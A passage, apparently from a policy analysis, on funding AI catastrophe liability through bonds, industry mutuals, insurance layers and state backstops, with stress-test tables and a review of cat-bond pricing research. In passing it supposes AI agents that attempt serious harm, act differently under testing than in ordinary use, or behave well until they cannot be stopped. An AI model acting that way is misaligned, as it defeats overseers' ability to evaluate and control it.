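If AI bonds reached the same share of the catastrophe bond market as cyber bonds, about 2%, they would provide roughly $1.35 billion. The $5 billion that Reti and Weil hope for would be about 7% of that market, and a quarter of what sponsors sold in the first ten and a half months of 2026.

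Investors have a reason to limit their holdings of AI bonds, because an AI disaster might hurt the stock market much more than a hurricane does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate that the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the return since ChatGPT's launch on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A pension fund with ordinary American shares therefore already has a large stake in AI going well, and a disaster that caused losses on an AI bond could lower the value of those shares at the same time.

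According to the same report, catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the capacity in the cyber insurance market. The test below uses a low estimate of $400 million for AI bonds, within the $350 million to $500 million that Reti and Weil expect at first, and a high estimate of $5 billion. For insurance, the low estimate is OpenAI's $300 million, and the high estimate is $3 billion, close to the most that reinsurers will pay for one ship.

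### What a mutual could collect

An industry mutual could be much larger, since its members would pay only after a loss. If five developers each promised $2 billion, the amount of cover Trout wants each to carry, the mutual could draw on $10 billion. If each promised $20 billion, about 8% of Anthropic's cash after its share sale, it could draw on $100 billion.

When one developer causes a disaster big enough to bankrupt it, it cannot pay its own assessment. The disaster may also hurt the others. If n developers each promise an amount A, and the survivors can pay only a fraction s of what they promised, the mutual collects

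(n − 1) × A × s.

Here n is 5 and s is one-half.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Promise from each developer | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Promises from all five | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Without the developer that failed | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| If the other four can pay half | $4 billion | $40 billion |

The mutual collects 40% of what its members promised, however much that was. With three members it would collect a third, and with ten it would collect 45%. Recruiting more developers therefore helps less than it might seem, because the halving causes most of the shortfall.

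Halving is an assumption, but AI companies can lose value quickly even without a disaster. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion, The Paypers reports. By November, some were considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion.

Developers also depend on one another as customers, suppliers and shareholders. Google and SpaceX both build AI models, so they would be obvious members of the mutual. Anthropic has commitments of about $121 billion to Google and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit. If Anthropic failed, both companies could lose one of their largest customers in the same month the mutual billed them for the disaster. Google would also lose money on its Anthropic shares.

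Broadcom has also agreed to cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion, on a $63 billion equipment deal if Anthropic cannot pay its rent. Columbia professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh said such supplier guarantees can make individual lenders safer while concentrating risk in the financial system, according to UA.News.

For the richest companies, halving is probably too harsh. A developer with $200 billion could lose half its cash and still pay $20 billion, unless its other creditors got there first. One with $5 billion couldn't pay that much even in a good year. To make its members' promises dependable, a mutual would need to base them on what each member could pay after a bad year for the whole industry, and perhaps collect part of the money in advance. It would also have to consider its members' credit. In October, Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so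 at least one rating agency saw a real chance that even a company with $132 billion might not pay its debts.

### How large a loss could be

The test uses five losses, each ten times larger than the one before. None is a forecast, but each is roughly the size of an actual event or an estimate.

| Loss | Something of roughly that size |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | Anthropic's $1.5 billion legal settlement |
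| $10 billion | Insurance claims from California's Camp Fire, $8.4 billion |
| $100 billion | Damage to the public from Fukushima, more than $90 billion by one estimate |
| $1 trillion | Below the several trillion dollars of lost output in one AI scenario |
| $10 trillion | The value of the American lives lost to COVID-19, at $10 million each |

The trillion-dollar scenario comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which draws on studies of cyber catastrophes. Most of the loss comes from the economic slowdown that follows the damage. The paper uses the September 11 attacks as an example and puts their total cost at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which lost lives and property account for $56 billion, or 37%.

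COVID-19 gives a sense of scale for the largest loss. It killed more than a million people in the United States. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. One million deaths at that value come to $10 trillion, before counting illness or lost output. A virus that someone designed with an AI system's help could cause harm on that scale.

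A developer would not be liable for all of these losses. Courts often refuse claims from businesses that lost income but had no property damage of their own, as they did after the Baltimore bridge collapse, and they might award much less than $10 million for a death. For simplicity, the test assumes that one developer legally owes the full amount, which overstates what any layer would have to pay but not what people would lose.

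### The stress test

The low tower is close to what might be possible within a year or two. The high tower assumes that a government requires developers to pledge far more money and provides a $100 billion backstop for AI, which does not exist now. That amount equals the yearly cap on the US terrorism insurance program.

| Layer, from the bottom up | Low tower | High tower |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's pledged collateral | $2 billion | $10 billion |
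| Commercial insurance | $0.3 billion | $3 billion |
| Mutual's assessments | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Catastrophe bonds | $0.4 billion | $5 billion |
| State backstop | None | $100 billion |
| Total on paper | $12.7 billion | $218 billion |
| Total if the mutual collects only 40% | $6.7 billion | $158 billion |

Each layer starts covering losses where the one below it is supposed to end. In the high tower, the mutual covers losses from $13 billion to $113 billion, the bonds from $113 billion to $118 billion, and the state from $118 billion to $218 billion.

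| Loss, high tower | Collateral | Insurers | Mutual | Bonds | State | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 40 | 5 | 100 | 842 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3 | 40 | 5 | 100 | 9,842 |

| Loss, low tower | Collateral | Insurers | Mutual | Bonds | State | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
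| 10 | 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 0 | – | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 | – | 93.3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 | – | 993.3 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 | – | 9,993.3 |

The $10 billion result for the low tower may be too pessimistic. A loss of that size might bankrupt a small developer without hurting its rivals. The four remaining developers could then pay the mutual's whole $7.7 billion share out of the $8 billion they had promised, and victims would be paid in full.

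In the $100 billion row of the high tower, victims go without $47 billion that the mutual was supposed to pay but could not. Investors have $5 billion in an account and the state has promised $100 billion, but neither pays, because the bonds attach only when losses reach $113 billion and the state's layer only at $118 billion.

The contracts could fix this by making each layer start when the layers below have paid all they can. The bonds would then pay $5 billion and the state $42 billion, and victims of the $100 billion disaster would be paid in full. Bond investors would charge more, because they would be insuring the other developers' ability to pay as well as the disaster. A government might accept that risk more easily, but it should know that doing so would start its backstop at $58 billion instead of $118 billion.

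Without that wording, the developer still owes the missing $47 billion. Anthropic might have enough cash to pay it. But if it had $200 billion left after losing its collateral, and suppliers claimed $300 billion, victims would receive about $27 billion of the $47 billion and lose the other $20 billion. A developer with $5 billion would add almost nothing and could not have pledged the $10 billion at the bottom of the tower.

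For a $1 trillion loss, the private layers of the high tower provide $58 billion, or less than 6%. Adding the state's $100 billion brings the total to about 16%. If Anthropic were the developer and could somehow hand over the other $227 billion it had after its share sale, victims would still receive less than 40% of their losses. To cover everything beyond the private layers, the state would have to pay $942 billion, more than nine times the backstop in the example.

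The layers would leave more than 98% of a $10 trillion loss unpaid. Doubling every private layer would raise the private share from 0.6% of the loss to 1.2%. After a loss that large, the government would decide who received money and how much, whatever the contracts said, and it might have trouble borrowing enough.

### How the earlier towers compare

Existing layers for other risks give some idea of how ambitious the high tower is. In the table, money set aside includes insurance bought before the loss, although an insurer's payment is also a promise. The nuclear, shipping and terrorism limits are for 2026.

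| Case | Largest loss paid | Money set aside | Money promised | Above the top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear power | $71 million, including expenses | $500 million per site | About $15.8 billion from reactor owners | No claim has got there; Congress would have to act |
| Fukushima | More than $90 billion of damage to the public | A comparatively small policy | Unlimited liability for the owner | Japan created a body to fund the owner's payments |
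| Shipping clubs | The Dali claim, over $2.8 billion and not yet final | Up to $3.25 billion of reinsurance, plus $6.8 billion in club reserves | Overspill calls that bring the ceiling to about $9 billion | No claim has got there; the shipowner would owe the rest |
| American terrorism program | Nothing | No federal fund | Up to $100 billion a year from insurers and the Treasury together | Neither would have to pay |
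| PG&E in 2018 | Insurance of $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion, including a $200 million bond | None | PG&E went bankrupt and paid victims partly in shares |
| California Wildfire Fund | $1.13 billion to PG&E by June 2026 | $15.1 billion in cash and investments | Later contributions, plus up to $18 billion for newer fires | The Eaton Fire may show; the utility would owe the rest |
| World Bank pandemic bonds | $195.8 million | $320 million of bonds | $105 million of swaps | Countries and donors had to find the money |
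| Cyber catastrophe bonds | No known payout | $1.235 billion at the end of 2025 | None | The sponsoring insurer keeps the loss |

None of the towers in the table that were built before a disaster has yet paid as much as $3 billion for a single event. The high tower for AI depends on a mutual collecting $40 billion from four companies during an industry crisis. That is about 14 times the Dali claim, and outside reinsurers, not club members, bore most of that claim.

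Fukushima is the only case in the table where victims received payments on the scale of the $100 billion test, and the state stepped in after the owner's money ran out. Private insurers paid about $59 billion after the September 11 attacks because their policies had not excluded terrorism. Silent AI cover might produce another large payment like this, but probably only once, since insurers already have approved AI exclusions they can add to their policies.

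## Whether markets can price extreme AI risk

A layer of AI catastrophe bonds might hold only a few billion dollars, but Reti and Weil hope the bonds would also push developers to be safer, because investors would form their own views of how dangerous each developer is and price the bonds accordingly.

A catastrophe bond for AI risk could sell without pricing the risk accurately or encouraging developers to take more care. The World Bank's pandemic bonds sold easily, yet nobody can tell from their price whether investors had judged the risk well. Even an accurate price might cost a developer too little to change its plans. Developers could still have a reason to take care if the price were inaccurate, as long as safer ones paid less than riskier ones.

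### One price, two unknowns

The spread on a catastrophe bond equals the expected loss times the multiple. Observers can see the spread but not the expected loss investors had in mind or the multiple they wanted. A 12% spread fits an expected loss of 2% with a multiple of 6 as well as it fits an expected loss of 6% with a multiple of 2. If every catastrophe wiped out the bond, an expected loss of 2% would mean one catastrophe about every 50 years, and 6% would mean one about every 17.

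Medina and Wei give a formula for a simplified bond that pays no interest and repays $1 if nothing goes wrong. Investors buy it for

P = 1 − (1 + τ) × E,

where E is the expected loss and τ is the extra they charge, as a proportion of E. If the bond sells for 88 cents, then (1 + τ) × E is 0.12, and countless pairs of τ and E give that answer.

For a hurricane bond, a modelling firm estimates E. There is no accepted model of AI harms, so an analyst would have to borrow a multiple from another kind of bond, and the result depends heavily on which kind they choose.

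| Source of the multiple | Multiple | Expected loss implied by a 12% spread | Catastrophe about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank pandemic bonds, Class B | 1.5 | 8% | 13 years |
| Average property catastrophe bond, 2025 | 2.97 | 4% | 25 years |
| PG&E's wildfire bond | 7.4 | 1.6% | 62 years |
| Beazley's early cyber bonds | 10.7 | 1.1% | 89 years |

The table exaggerates the problem somewhat, because safer bonds tend to have higher multiples. But even two recent bonds with modelled expected losses close to 2%, one for terrorism and one for cyberattacks, had multiples of 2.8 and 5.1. Those multiples would imply expected losses of 4.3% and 2.4%.

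Comparing developers might work better. Suppose two of them sell bonds with identical terms on the same day, at spreads of 12% and 9%. If investors set both spreads at the same multiple of expected loss, they think the first developer's expected loss is a third higher, whatever the multiple is. The comparison would be misleading if investors charged one developer extra just because they knew less about it.

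### Why catastrophe cover costs more than expected losses

USAA, a mutual insurer for American military families, sponsored one of the first large catastrophe bonds in June 1997. The modelling firm AIR estimated the expected loss at 0.63% a year. Froot (1999), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, calculated that investors received a spread of 5.76%, or 9.1 times the expected loss. Investors wanted about three times as many bonds as USAA was selling, and within days the spread had fallen to around 4.5%, about 7 times the expected loss, although the chance of a hurricane had not changed.

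California's public earthquake insurer also planned a bond, in 1996, but Berkshire Hathaway offered it reinsurance for less. Even at the lower price, the premium was 6.3 times the expected loss. Berkshire's market value rose by almost $300 million more than overall market movements would explain, which suggests that shareholders thought California had overpaid.

Froot then examined more than 4,000 layers of reinsurance from 1970 to 1998. After Hurricane Andrew in August 1992, the average multiple rose by about 3 in one year. By 1998, prices had fallen to about half their peak.

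Froot and O'Connell explain how to tell whether insurers have learned that hurricanes are more dangerous than they had thought or reinsurers have run short of capital. The price of reinsurance should rise in both cases. The amount sold should rise if insurers expect larger losses, because they want more reinsurance, but fall if reinsurers are short of capital. The amount fell after Hurricane Andrew, which suggests a shortage of capital.

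Cover fell most, and prices rose most, for insurers with the most exposure to hurricanes and to the southeastern United States. Froot saw this as strong evidence of a capital shortage, but it is a little less conclusive than he suggests, because reinsurers that had become more afraid of hurricanes might also have sold less cover. The later fall in prices is hard to explain by reinsurers learning about the risk, since a few years without a great hurricane provide very little evidence about the chance of one.

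More recent evidence also suggests that catastrophe bond prices depend heavily on investors' own finances. Tomunen (2019), in *Failure to Share Natural Disaster Risk*, found that a measure of how much financial intermediaries value an extra dollar explains 71% of the variation in the bonds' expected returns. An AI developer that sold a bond after a bad hurricane season might therefore pay a much higher spread than one that sold it a few years later, even if their systems were equally dangerous.

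A bond's multiple can also change because the model used to estimate its expected loss changes. Between 1997 and 1999, the spread on USAA's bonds fell from 5.76% to 3.66%, and AIR cut its estimate of the expected loss from 0.63% to 0.44%, so the multiple fell only from 9.1 to 8.3. AIR's estimate fell because AIR had changed its model, even though USAA was insuring slightly more property. Under the 1997 model, the expected loss would have risen by roughly 5%, and the 1999 multiple would have been about 5.5. If a model update can change a hurricane bond's multiple this much, an AI bond's multiple would mean very little until modellers agreed on a method.

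Froot considered eight explanations for why cover was expensive and why insurers bought so little of it. He found a shortage of capital and the market power of reinsurers the most convincing. He gave less weight to moral hazard and to adverse selection, in which the riskiest buyers are the keenest to buy cover, because a home insurer covers thousands of separate houses and has to disclose a lot about them, and outside firms model the risk. He thought both problems could be much worse for product liability, which is closer to the risk an AI developer would be insuring. Investors would probably charge extra to make up for these problems.

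### Risks whose probability experts dispute

Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers and found that all three groups were ambiguity averse, meaning they charged more for a risk when experts disagreed about its probability, even if the average estimate was the same.

Researchers asked one actuary to price a $100,000 loss with a 35% chance of happening. When experts agreed on the chance, the actuary quoted the expected loss, $35,000. When they disagreed, the actuary multiplied the expected loss by 1.25, wrote "Conf factor" beside the calculation, and quoted $43,750.

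Such margins can accumulate. An underwriter may add one without realizing that the actuary's figure already includes one. If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each added 25% to the figure they received, the final price would be almost twice the expected loss (1.25³ ≈ 1.95).

Froot points out that in standard economic theory, only the average estimate should matter. But an insurer that prices 1,000 policies with one model has good reason to worry about errors in the model, because an error would affect every policy. Managers also have personal reasons for caution. Kunreuther and colleagues note that an insolvency can ruin a manager's career, while shareholders can spread their money over many companies.

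Kunreuther and colleagues put earthquakes and leaking underground tanks in the hardest class of risks, where experts dispute both the probability and the size of the loss. Extreme AI risk belongs there too. When the researchers wrote, few insurers would cover the tanks, and American states had set up funds to cover them instead.

These surveys are more than thirty years old and used hypothetical contracts. Investors in real bonds have not always been so cautious. They accepted multiples below 2 on the World Bank's pandemic bonds, although the risk was new to the market. Some insurers may not have noticed how much AI risk they already hold. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, however, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system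 for governing autonomous agents.

An analyst could not correct the price of an AI bond by subtracting a standard charge for ambiguity, because that charge might be very large or close to zero.

### Capital waiting for a rare disaster

Insurers may avoid covering rare disasters even when they can estimate the odds. Jaffee and Russell (1997), in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, accept that imprecise probabilities are a problem but argue that the main one is the difficulty of holding enough capital.

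Suppose an insurer charges $2 million a year to cover a $100 million loss that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The price is twice the expected loss, but the insurer needs access to $100 million from the first day. It cannot easily save up the premiums because American accounting rules do not let it set up a reserve for a disaster that has not happened yet. In a year without a loss, the premium counts as profit and the government taxes it. At a 21% tax rate, the insurer would keep $1.58 million a year and need about 63 years to save $100 million, ignoring interest.

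Jaffee and Russell argue that an insurer holding a large stock of liquid assets to cover catastrophes is a tempting takeover target, because a buyer could take the assets and stop selling the insurance. The insurer's managers might then lose their jobs.

Warren Buffett told Berkshire's shareholders that other reinsurers were paying Berkshire fees just to guarantee that they could buy cover from it after a huge disaster, when capital is short. They would still have to pay for the cover itself. Froot points out that such a guarantee would be worth nothing in a market where capital moved freely.

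Catastrophe bonds avoid much of this because the special purpose vehicle holds the whole principal for a few years and nobody can take it over for its cash. Jaffee and Russell's argument is therefore a good reason to consider bonds for AI, even though investors will want a return on all the principal.

### Losses that arrive in a falling market

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2007), in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, studied a different kind of bond, one that defaults only in a severe economic crisis. They reason that a dollar is worth more to investors when they have lost money elsewhere, so a bond that fails in a crisis should pay more than an equally risky one that fails at random.

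Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis next year, and an extra dollar is worth three times as much in a crisis as in normal times. If the average value of a dollar is 1, it is worth 0.83 in normal times and 2.5 in a crisis. Compare two bonds, each with a 2% chance of losing everything.

| | Hurricane bond | AI bond |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of total loss in normal times | 2% | 0 |
| Chance of total loss in a crisis | 2% | 20% |
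| Overall chance of total loss | 2% | 2% |
| Fair spread | 2% × 1 = 2% | 2% × 2.5 = 5% |

Investors would require a multiple of 2.5 on the AI bond even before charging for its novelty, its vague wording or their own shortage of capital. The calculation is the same whether the crisis causes the AI disaster or the disaster causes the crisis. Someone who expected the AI bond to have the same multiple as the hurricane bond would infer a 5% chance of disaster.

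Investors do not always demand this extra return. Coval and colleagues examined securities built from insurance against the default of large companies. The safest had AAA ratings and would lose money only if defaults became extremely widespread. From 2004 to 2007, their spreads were similar to those of ordinary AAA corporate bonds. Coval and colleagues estimated that investors could have earned four to five times as much for similar economic risks by trading stock market options. They concluded that many investors had relied on ratings, which describe how likely a default is but not the economic conditions in which it would happen.

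The cost of insuring against an economic catastrophe then soared with the financial crisis, rising more than 100-fold between 2005 and September 2008, as Seo and Wachter report in *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?* They treat the prices of the safest securities as a guide to how likely investors think an extreme event is. If that guide is reliable, investors changed their estimate very quickly.

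Investors could underprice the risk of an AI bond in the same way. If they saw a 2% expected loss, they might compare it with a hurricane bond with the same figure and ask for the same spread. The bond would sell well, and the low spread would make AI look safer than the investors' own assumptions implied.

Hurricane bonds may not be completely separate from the economy. Dieckmann (2011), in *A Consumption-Based Evaluation of the Cat Bond Market*, found that catastrophe bond returns correlate significantly with consumption. But unlike a hurricane, an AI catastrophe might destroy much of the value of the world's largest companies.

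### Betting against technology shares

Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI disaster would probably drive down AI companies' shares. They suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks while collecting interest on the bonds.

The usual way to do this is a short sale, in which an investor borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less. Suppose an investor holds $100 million of an AI bond with a 12% spread and wants the short sale to replace the whole principal after a disaster. In the table, technology shares are assumed to return 8 percentage points a year more than cash on average, a difference the short seller has to pay.

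| Fall in shares after the disaster | Shares the investor must short | Average yearly cost | Left from the $12 million spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $250 million | $20 million | −$8 million |
| 60% | $167 million | $13.3 million | −$1.3 million |
| 80% | $125 million | $10 million | $2 million |

The hedge uses up most or all of the spread unless shares fall by well over half. It also risks large losses in a good year for shares. If technology shares rose by 30%, an investor with a $250 million short position would lose $75 million, more than six times what the bond paid.

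Put options, which give the holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price, would limit that loss. But Coval and colleagues found that option sellers charge heavily for protection against a crash, so investors would want a higher spread on the bond to cover the cost of the options.

Short selling may also be a poor hedge for the bond. An AI agent that cut off one region's electricity could exhaust a $500 million bond without moving the stock market much, and might even help the developer's rivals. Share prices could instead collapse because AI companies had disappointing profits, giving the short seller a windfall unconnected to any disaster.

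Hedging might still suit a few specialist funds. A pension fund that already owns many technology shares could hedge more cheaply by selling some of them. But hedging passes the risk of a crash to another investor, so investors as a group would still own both the shares and the bonds.

### Extinction and very large losses

In Coval and colleagues' framework, a dollar becomes more valuable as conditions get worse, but this stops being true if everyone is dead. A bond that lost its principal only if humanity became extinct would need no extra spread, whether the yearly chance of extinction was 1% or 10%, because its investors would have no use for the money they lost. The bond also couldn't compensate victims, since none would be alive to collect a payout.

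The spread on an ordinary AI bond could therefore fall as AI became more dangerous. Suppose there is a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that people would survive, and investors want a spread of six times that chance, or 12%. If AI then became so powerful that half of those disasters would kill everyone, investors would count only the remaining 1%, and the spread would fall to 6%.

Reti and Weil argue that their bonds would also reduce the chance of extinction by encouraging better safety practices. This is plausible where the same precaution helps prevent both extinction and the smaller disasters the bonds cover, as better security might. But a developer could earn a good score by preventing power cuts and data thefts while doing little about a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it.

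The economist Martin Weitzman identified a related problem with disasters short of extinction. In a 2009 paper on climate change, he argued that people with little data about extreme outcomes should also be unsure how quickly such outcomes become less likely as they get worse. This uncertainty gives the distribution of losses a fat tail, in which the chance of a loss falls slowly as its size grows, so the worst outcomes can account for most of the average loss.

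The stress test in the previous section used five losses, each ten times larger than the one before. Suppose the smallest has a 1% chance each year. Below, each loss is a tenth as likely as the one before it in the thinner tail, and a fifth as likely in the fatter tail.

| Loss | Yearly chance, thinner tail | Average yearly harm | Yearly chance, fatter tail | Average yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
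| $1 billion | 1% | $10 million | 1% | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $10 million | 0.2% | $20 million |
| $100 billion | 0.01% | $10 million | 0.04% | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.001% | $10 million | 0.008% | $80 million |
| $10 trillion | 0.0001% | $10 million | 0.0016% | $160 million |
| Total | 1.11% | $50 million | 1.25% | $310 million |

A bond covering losses from $500 million to $1 billion would lose all its principal in any of these disasters. Its expected loss would be 1.11% with the thinner tail and 1.25% with the fatter one, a difference investors could never detect. Yet the average harm to society is six times larger with the fatter tail, and more than half of that harm comes from a disaster that would exceed every layer in the tower.

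Weitzman went further, arguing that people should be willing to pay almost anything to avoid a risk if its tail is fat enough, the possible harm has no limit, and they value each dollar more as they become poorer. William Nordhaus and other critics replied that this result depends on special assumptions about the tail and about people's preferences. Weitzman accepted that some limit must apply in practice, but the amount people should be willing to pay then depends heavily on where the analyst sets that limit. His argument is more useful as a warning about prices drawn from the lower part of a distribution than as a way to calculate what society should pay.

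### What interest rates suggest

In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for investors' views of AI in a much larger market. They argue that people save less if they expect to become far richer soon or to die soon. Borrowers must then offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to attract savings.

A standard version of the relationship is

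r = ρ + γg + p,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and expected growth is 2%, the rate is 3% when nobody expects extinction. A 3% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 6%, but so would expected growth of 5% a year. A high rate cannot show which of the two investors expect.

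A low long-term real interest rate is more informative than a high one, because it suggests that investors expect neither very rapid growth nor extinction from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the theory with data from several countries, where long-term real rates tend to be higher when expected growth is higher. Long-term rates were low when they first published the argument in early 2023, and they concluded that investors did not expect either outcome soon.

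One objection is that investors who expect extinction can hardly profit from being right. Selling long-term bonds would pay off only if other investors came to share their fear while there was still time to spend the money. Someone who expected extinction in ten years might borrow and spend more now, but banks limit how much people can borrow.

Fear of a disaster that people would survive lowers interest rates, because someone who thinks AI might destroy their job or cause a depression has a reason to save more. Hopes and fears about AI could therefore offset each other and leave rates unchanged, even if investors took all of them seriously. Government borrowing, central banks and spending on data centers also move rates, so a rise would not be clear evidence about AI either.

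### If nobody buys the bonds

Reti and Weil argue that if AI bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this could indicate that the risk of catastrophe is higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

USAA's history is a problem for this argument, because its first attempt to sell a hurricane bond, in 1996, failed for reasons unrelated to the risk of hurricanes. Few investors understood the bond, rating agencies had no criteria for it, and legal, regulatory and tax questions were unresolved. A year later, investors wanted three times as many bonds as USAA was offering.

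The other difficulty is that developers know far more about their systems than investors do. Suppose a safe developer's bond has an expected loss of 1% and a risky developer's has 5%. Investors want a spread of four times the expected loss. The safe developer will pay up to 8% for cover and the risky one up to 25%.

| | Safe developer | Risky developer |
|---|---|---|
| Spread if investors can tell them apart | 4%, so it buys | 20%, so it buys |
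| Spread if investors charge both for the average risk of 3% | 12%, so it refuses | 12%, so it buys |
| Spread once investors realize that only the risky developer is buying | 20%, so it refuses | 20%, so it buys |

An outsider would see that the safe developer could not sell a bond on acceptable terms and might conclude that it was the dangerous one. This is adverse selection, which can shut down a market where every sale would have been worthwhile if both sides had had the same information.

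Reti and Weil would use audits, public disclosure and the Catastrophic Risk Index to narrow the gap between what developers and investors know. That would help if the index captured what developers' staff know. Until it did, investors might reasonably take a developer's eagerness to buy a lot of cover as a sign that its risk is high.

An unsold bond would be better evidence in a mature market. If investors bought other AI bonds with the same contract but refused one developer's bond even at a very high spread, regulators should want to know why. A sudden price change in an existing bond could also be useful. PG&E's bond lost most of its value well before investigators announced the cause of the Camp Fire. If the price of one developer's bond dropped after a worrying test result while other catastrophe bonds held steady, AI would be the most likely explanation.

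The same gap in knowledge limits how far prices could make developers safer. If investors cannot tell that a safeguard works, they charge the same with it or without it. If they can tell, the developer has an incentive to adopt it, even after a general rise in multiples. For example, if a hurricane pushed all multiples up to 9, a developer whose safeguard had cut its expected loss from 2% to 1% would pay 9% instead of 18%.

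### Tests and scenarios in place of past losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, it would double nine times during a three-year bond, for example from one hour to 512 hours. Claims from the first year would be a poor guide to the systems in use in the third. The report also warns that agents' reliability is improving more slowly than their abilities.

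It suggests using scores from performance tests as "quasi-actuarial data". Tests have the advantage of being available before anything goes wrong, but they measure only part of what an investor needs to know. In a simplified example, agents carry out a billion tasks a year. In one task in 10 million, an agent attempts something seriously harmful. One attempt in 100 gets past other companies' defences, and one in 100 of those becomes a catastrophe:

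1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.01 catastrophes a year.

If each of the three rates could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.27 a year. Tests might establish how often agents attempt harm, which would narrow the range to 0.001–0.09, although agents may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. The extremes of either range require every uncertain rate to be wrong in the same direction, but even a much smaller error would change the price a lot.

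Scenarios can also help estimate the size of the loss. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the US government to copy an exercise from its terrorism insurance program. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and makes most insurers in the program estimate what they would have to pay. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centers in Virginia with a malware attack on a large cloud provider. In an earlier exercise, an imaginary attack on nuclear power plants produced total losses of more than $240 billion.

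Carpenter and colleagues argue that a similar exercise for AI would be cheap (the terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run) and would give insurers practice thinking about events that have never happened. They accept that AI catastrophes may be harder to imagine than terrorist attacks, could be global, and might set off further disasters.

The exercise estimates the cost of an attack but not its likelihood. It is therefore more useful for a mutual or a state backstop, whose payments depend on the size of the loss, than for a bond near the bottom of the range, which any very large disaster would exhaust. Insurers would also count only the losses their policies cover, and many are preparing to exclude AI.

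Records of AI incidents are not yet enough to estimate the probability of an extreme loss. Martin Eling's study, summarized by Homeland Security News Wire, found that reported incidents and lawsuits grew by about 30% to 62% a year, depending on the database. He warns against using these figures as estimates of insured losses, because they partly reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting. He recommends pricing from scenarios, with narrow cover and low limits.

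Investors could deal with some of this uncertainty by offering one-year bonds and setting a new price after each round of tests. The developer would then pay for the risk of its current systems instead of last year's. But investors could also refuse to renew after alarming test results, and the developer would lose its cover just as a catastrophe became more likely.
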